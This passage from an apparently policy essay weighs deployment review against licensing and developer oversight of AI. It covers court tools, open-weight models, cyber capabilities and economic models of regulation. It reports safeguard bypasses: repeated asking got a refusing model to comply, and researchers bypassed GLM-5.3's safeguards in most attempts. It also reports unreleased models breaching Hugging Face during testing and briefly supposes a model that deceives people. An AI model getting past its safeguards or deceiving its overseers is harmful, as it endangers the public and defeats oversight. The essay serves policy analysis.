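| Judicial council or court administration | Which products courts may use, and their test results | Judges and their colleagues are checking themselves |
| Legislature | General duties to test and publish, and the money for them | Can't make judges follow a score, as Kentucky found |
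| Product regulator | A product before or after its maker sells it to courts | May belong to a government that is a party to cases |
| Outside researchers | Patterns across thousands of decisions | Depend on courts for data and can't order changes |

The judiciary's own administration should have the power to approve or withdraw a tool, which is roughly how New York already works. As a check on the administration, people outside the courts should test the tools and publish the results, including how judges' decisions changed after a tool was introduced. Stevenson's study of Kentucky's bail reform is a good precedent. Stevenson, who had no authority over judges, showed more about the reform than any test of the score could have.

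The EU's AI Act tries to draw a similar line. Its postponed duties for AI in justice begin in December 2027. National authorities will then supervise the products that help judges research and interpret the law, but Article 74 bars that supervision from affecting judges' independence. An authority could therefore make a firm fix a tool that misses arguments, but couldn't tell a judge to reopen a ruling the tool had influenced. The losing party would have to ask for that on appeal, and would first need to know the judge had used the tool.

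## Harms that deployment review can miss or catch too late

A court, hospital or police force can review a system it has decided to use, but nobody makes such a decision when a criminal downloads a model or when Larkfield's own engineers let Heron write their code. Other harms build up across many deployments that each pass review, and some harms are permanent by the time a reviewer hears about them. Supporters of licensing and of developer supervision think these gaps are too large for governments to rely on deployment review alone.

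### Harm with no deployer to review

Browser makers may publish the code for a security fix before users get the update. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed one click from the victim.

The browser's makers can protect users by releasing fixes sooner, the kind of defence recommended by people who think safety depends on context. But deployment review plays no part in that defence, because only the attacker has deployed the model.

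Someone who asks Heron about chest pains at home has no hospital board to review the system for them either, since Larkfield is the only organisation involved. Harm can also start inside the developer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models behind July's break-in at Hugging Face were unreleased and under test, so no customer could have reviewed them.

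### Harm that adds up across acceptable uses

Suppose ten employers use AI to sort job applications. Each reviews its own system and finds that it wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, fewer than its staff used to. If the systems make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten trillion. If they all run on the same model and make identical mistakes, all ten will reject one qualified applicant in twenty.

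Each employer's review gives the same 5% in both cases. To see the difference, someone would have to compare the employers' decisions about the same people, which no single employer can do. Real systems would fall between these extremes, because employers give a model different instructions.

Some effects appear even when every system works as intended. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the effects that are hard to assess before people use AI in the market. One school can measure how its pupils' marks change when they use Heron, but it can't measure what happens to the value of a school certificate when pupils everywhere have the same help. A licence limited to a few grave dangers wouldn't catch this either, so this gap in deployment review is a weak reason to prefer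 licensing.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

In June, Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because every request passed through a service it ran. When people download a model's weights and run it on their own machines, the developer cannot shut it off.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to filter requests or to improve its safeguards when someone finds a way round them. Larkfield could publish a safer version of Heron, but attackers would keep the old one.

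Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when its weights are released, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse it with little effort. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the tasks AISI's testers gave it, they got it to comply without reversing this training, by asking again a few times.

Later models haven't fixed this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer. But the safety group SaferAI found that the previous version refused none of the group's offensive cyber tasks or biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

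Open weights also have benefits, some of which make deployment review easier. AISI notes that an organisation can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw the model later. A hospital with its own copy of Heron would know it was still using the version it had tested.

### How much time a withheld release buys

Even if Larkfield never publishes Heron's weights, another company will probably publish a model that is just as good. Larkfield's restraint therefore delays the public release of such a model, and researchers have tried to estimate the delay by measuring how far open models trail closed ones.

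In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for the open models it had tested in 2025. It used 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks on networks with no active defenders. Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the newer GLM-5.3.

The gap in general ability looks smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score. By this measure, the best open model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the date chosen, since Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

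The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make open models look closer than they are.

Raschka also points out that companies may have had models this good before they released any. A company that keeps a new model private may therefore gain more time than these figures suggest, particularly since rivals can't copy a model by distillation without sending it questions.

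Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues judged in late September that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. In the intervening five months or so, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The head start was clearly worth having, although flaws still have to be repaired once they are found, and many organisations take months to install updates.

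In AISI's tests, the best open model of June 2026 matched closed models from the previous November and February, which were well behind Mythos Preview. Uren (2026) therefore seems to have been a few months early when he argued that June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from criminals.

### When rules on downstream firms backfire

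Reviewers may demand good results from the software firm that builds a hospital product on Heron but nothing from Larkfield. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule of this kind can make the product less safe.

In the simplest version of their game, Larkfield goes first and brings Heron to a safety level *d*. The firm then raises the product to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more money, which the two companies share, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If Larkfield's share of the revenue is *k*, and one unit of safety earns or costs 1, then the profits are:

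- Larkfield: *ks* − *d*²
- The firm: (1 − *k*)*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Suppose they split the revenue equally, so *k* is 0.5. With no rule, Larkfield stops at a safety level of 0.25, because more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The firm adds another 0.25 and stops for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

Now a regulator requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but Larkfield now knows that the firm must reach 0.4 even without help. If Larkfield does no safety work, it still collects half the revenue, or 0.20, and has no costs. That is more than 0.19, so Larkfield stops doing safety work. The firm does all the work, stops at 0.4 and keeps a profit of only 0.04.

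The table applies the same equations to stricter rules and to rules on Larkfield:

| Minimum safety required | Larkfield's safety work | Final safety | Larkfield's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 from the firm | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 from the firm | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 from Larkfield | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 from Larkfield and 1 from the firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

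When the developer and the firm split revenue equally, only minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Lower ones change nothing, and higher ones raise safety but leave the firm worse off. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on the firm will backfire. The range of harmful rules widens as the developer's share grows. This is worrying for frontier models, because few companies make them and those companies can negotiate a large share.

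The last row is the most surprising because both companies earn more under strict rules than under none. They could agree privately to do the same amount of work, but once Larkfield had done its part, the other firm would make more money by doing less than it promised. A legal minimum makes the promise believable, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. The researchers also ran 49,686 versions of a more complicated game, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found some rules that backfired and others that helped everyone.

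A weak rule can backfire only if customers already pay for safety. If hospitals can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, neither company earns anything by making it safer, so without a rule there is no safety work for a weak rule to reduce. In the game, the firm can also make up for any safety work that Larkfield skips. If Heron has learned to deceive people, the firm probably can't fix that, and regulating only the firm could have worse results in reality than in the game.

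### Why adoption should be gradual, and different in each sector

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. They consider many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. If the new technology is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal it, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back and will go on suffering damage. The longer no disaster occurs, the more reason people have to think the technology is safe.

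Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, give a formula for the greatest damage at which a sector should still adopt. If a sector's yearly output with the new technology is 1, it amounts to adopting when:

1 − *x* > *μλη* × [*x* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1) / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the sector's gain this year, where *x* is what it would produce with the old technology. The first part of the right side is the chance of getting trapped this year, which is the product of the probability that the technology is dangerous (*μ*), the yearly chance of a disaster if it is (*λ*), and the chance that the sector then can't switch back (*η*). The expression in brackets is the long-run loss from being trapped. *D* is the yearly damage, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

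Suppose the old technology produces 0.8 and grows at 2%, the new one grows at 4%, and the discount rate is 6%. If *μ* is 50%, *λ* is 10% and *η* is 50%, the chance of getting trapped is 2.5% a year, and only sectors where the damage would be below 0.76 should adopt the new technology. If some years pass without a disaster and *μ* falls to 20%, the limit rises to 1 and more sectors can adopt it, even without counting its growing lead. The best path is therefore gradual, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that it typically starts slowly and speeds up.

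They also find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. A more productive technology is worth more each year, but it also does more harm to a sector that can't stop using it.

Left to themselves, firms don't adopt the technology at the right pace, because they ignore some of the harm they do to others. A single tax on everyone who uses it helps but generally isn't enough. Suppose an insurer and a power company would each gain 5 a year from using Heron. The insurer's use would do an expected 2 of harm to other people and the power company's would do 10, so only the insurer should go ahead. A tax of 4 stops neither, while a tax of 6 stops both. According to Quartz, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively suggest combining a tax with sector-specific restrictions.

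This part of their argument supports reviewing AI use by use. But their formula treats sectors as separate decision-makers who know how bad the damage could be. It leaves out a criminal with a downloaded model, who belongs to no sector and pays no tax. A sector that can always switch back has an *η* of zero, so under the formula it should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, regardless of any harm the technology does before the sector switches back.

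### What people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's main analysis, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questions this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He shows that the case for delay depends heavily on how regulators learn. If they learn from real use, adopting sooner is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for early adoption is even stronger if people can reverse it.

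In the notation above, the chance of discovering the danger in a given year is *μλ* if evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. If evidence comes only from use, the chance is closer to *μλa*, where *a* is the share of the economy using the technology. If nobody uses it, *a* is then zero, and we learn nothing about the danger by waiting.

Each description fits some of AI's dangers. Larkfield can test in a laboratory whether Heron helps volunteers grow a harmless organism, so it can learn about that danger while it waits. Kentucky could not have learned from a laboratory test how its judges would treat risk scores after several years. Gans's argument is therefore most convincing for ordinary deployments, where mistakes are limited and somebody is counting them, and weakest for dangers whose first sign would be a catastrophe.

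### A release decision worked through

The expected value of releasing a model can depend heavily on whether it can be withdrawn. Suppose a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 40 in each period. Nobody knows beforehand whether it is dangerous, but everyone knows after one period of use.

In the first period, the model is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40, or 2, on average. A developer that can withdraw the model will keep it in use for the second period only if it is safe, which adds an average of 0.8 × 10, or 8. If the developer can't withdraw it, the second period is worth an average of 2 again, even though everyone now knows whether the model is dangerous. Waiting one period for a perfect test gives up the 2 from the first period but keeps the 8 from the second.

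| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with the power to withdraw | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Release now, with no way back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Gans's conclusion holds in the first row but fails in the second. The model and the odds are the same in both, but releasing it now is the best choice if the developer can withdraw the model later and the worst if the developer can't.

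Real tests miss some dangerous models. Suppose a test passes every safe model but catches a share *c* of the dangerous ones. Each dangerous model it misses causes a net loss of 30 in the second period, so waiting is worth 8 − 0.2 × (1 − *c*) × 30 = 2 + 6*c*. This is more than 4 whenever *c* is above one third, so even a fairly poor test is worth waiting for before an irreversible release. A test that also blocks safe models must catch more of the dangerous ones. If it wrongly fails a fifth of the safe models, it must catch more than three fifths of the dangerous ones to be worth waiting for.

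Over ten periods, an irreversible release is worth 20, waiting for a perfect test is worth 72, and a release that can be withdrawn is worth 74. Releasing early with the power to withdraw gains only 2 over waiting, all of it in the first period, while the loss from permanently releasing a dangerous model grows with every period. If the harm were 60 a period instead of 40, the first period would be worth −2, so waiting would be better even with the power to withdraw.

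The open-weight lag changes the calculation again. If another company will publish an equally capable model in the second period whatever Larkfield does, releasing Heron's weights now is still worth 4. Waiting is worth only 2 if nothing else changes, because Larkfield loses the first period's benefits and gets the same second period. Waiting therefore makes sense only if defenders use the time to cut the second period's harm from 40 to below 30, which they might do by finding and repairing thousands of software flaws.

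### What the equations leave out

All three analyses depend on numbers that nobody has, such as the 0.2 probability that a developer's model is dangerous. A company eager to sell will tend to guess low. The calculation also offsets one person's harm with another person's benefit. Larkfield's customers might get the benefit of 10 while strangers suffer the harm of 40, so a positive average of 2 doesn't mean the strangers are better off.

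The assumption that one period of use will show whether a deployment is harmful is especially generous. It may hold on a ward where a nurse checks fifty summaries a month. It doesn't hold for ten employers who each see an acceptable error rate, or for criminals who hide their activity. If the harm goes unnoticed during use, the power to withdraw the deployment is useless because nobody knows when to use it.

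Even a reversible release can do harm before anyone reverses it. In the example, that harm is 40 with a probability of 0.2, which society can absorb and recover from. An average isn't meaningful for a harm that ends society's ability to recover. For such harms, the equations add little to the obvious point that people should avoid steps they can't take back.

### What defenders of deployment review can reply

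Case-by-case review can cover the publication of Heron's weights as well as its use by hospitals and police forces. A reviewer can treat publication far more strictly than a trial on two wards because nobody can undo it. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. For Larkfield this would mean hosting Heron for a limited group first, then for the public, and considering open weights only after that. Every step but the last can be reversed, and reversibility accounts for the difference between 10 and 4 in the example. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that sector regulators can do all the reviewing, because somebody must review the release itself and have the power to stop it.

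Defenders of deployment review can add that a national licence has many of the same gaps. GLM-5.3 came from a Chinese company, and an American licence wouldn't have kept it off the internet. If an equally good open model is three to seven months away, governments may do more good by helping hospitals and water companies install fixes than by arguing over one company's release. Both sides could accept this, because delaying a release gives those organisations time to install the fixes. The argument is weaker when a company is the first to reach a new and dangerous ability, because no foreign copy exists yet.

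Reviewers can catch harms that add up across deployments by pooling what they learn. A regulator that collected results from all ten employers could spot the applicants whom all of them rejected. This requires shared records and someone with a duty to read them, but most reviews in American hospitals, courts and police forces have neither.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends starting with provisional rules and revising them as evidence comes in as the default for new technologies, which change quickly and which regulators at first know little about. But it also lists the possibility of extreme risks among the features that can call for special treatment, so even a strong supporter of this approach can make an exception for them.

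Defenders of deployment review have the least to say about a developer's internal use of its own models. They could treat Larkfield as a deployer like any other and require a review of its decision to let Heron write code or help design its successor. If Larkfield reviewed itself, as federal agencies do, it would have a much larger financial interest in the result than they have. An outside reviewer would need access to the company's staff, computers and unreleased models, and would in practice be supervising the developer.
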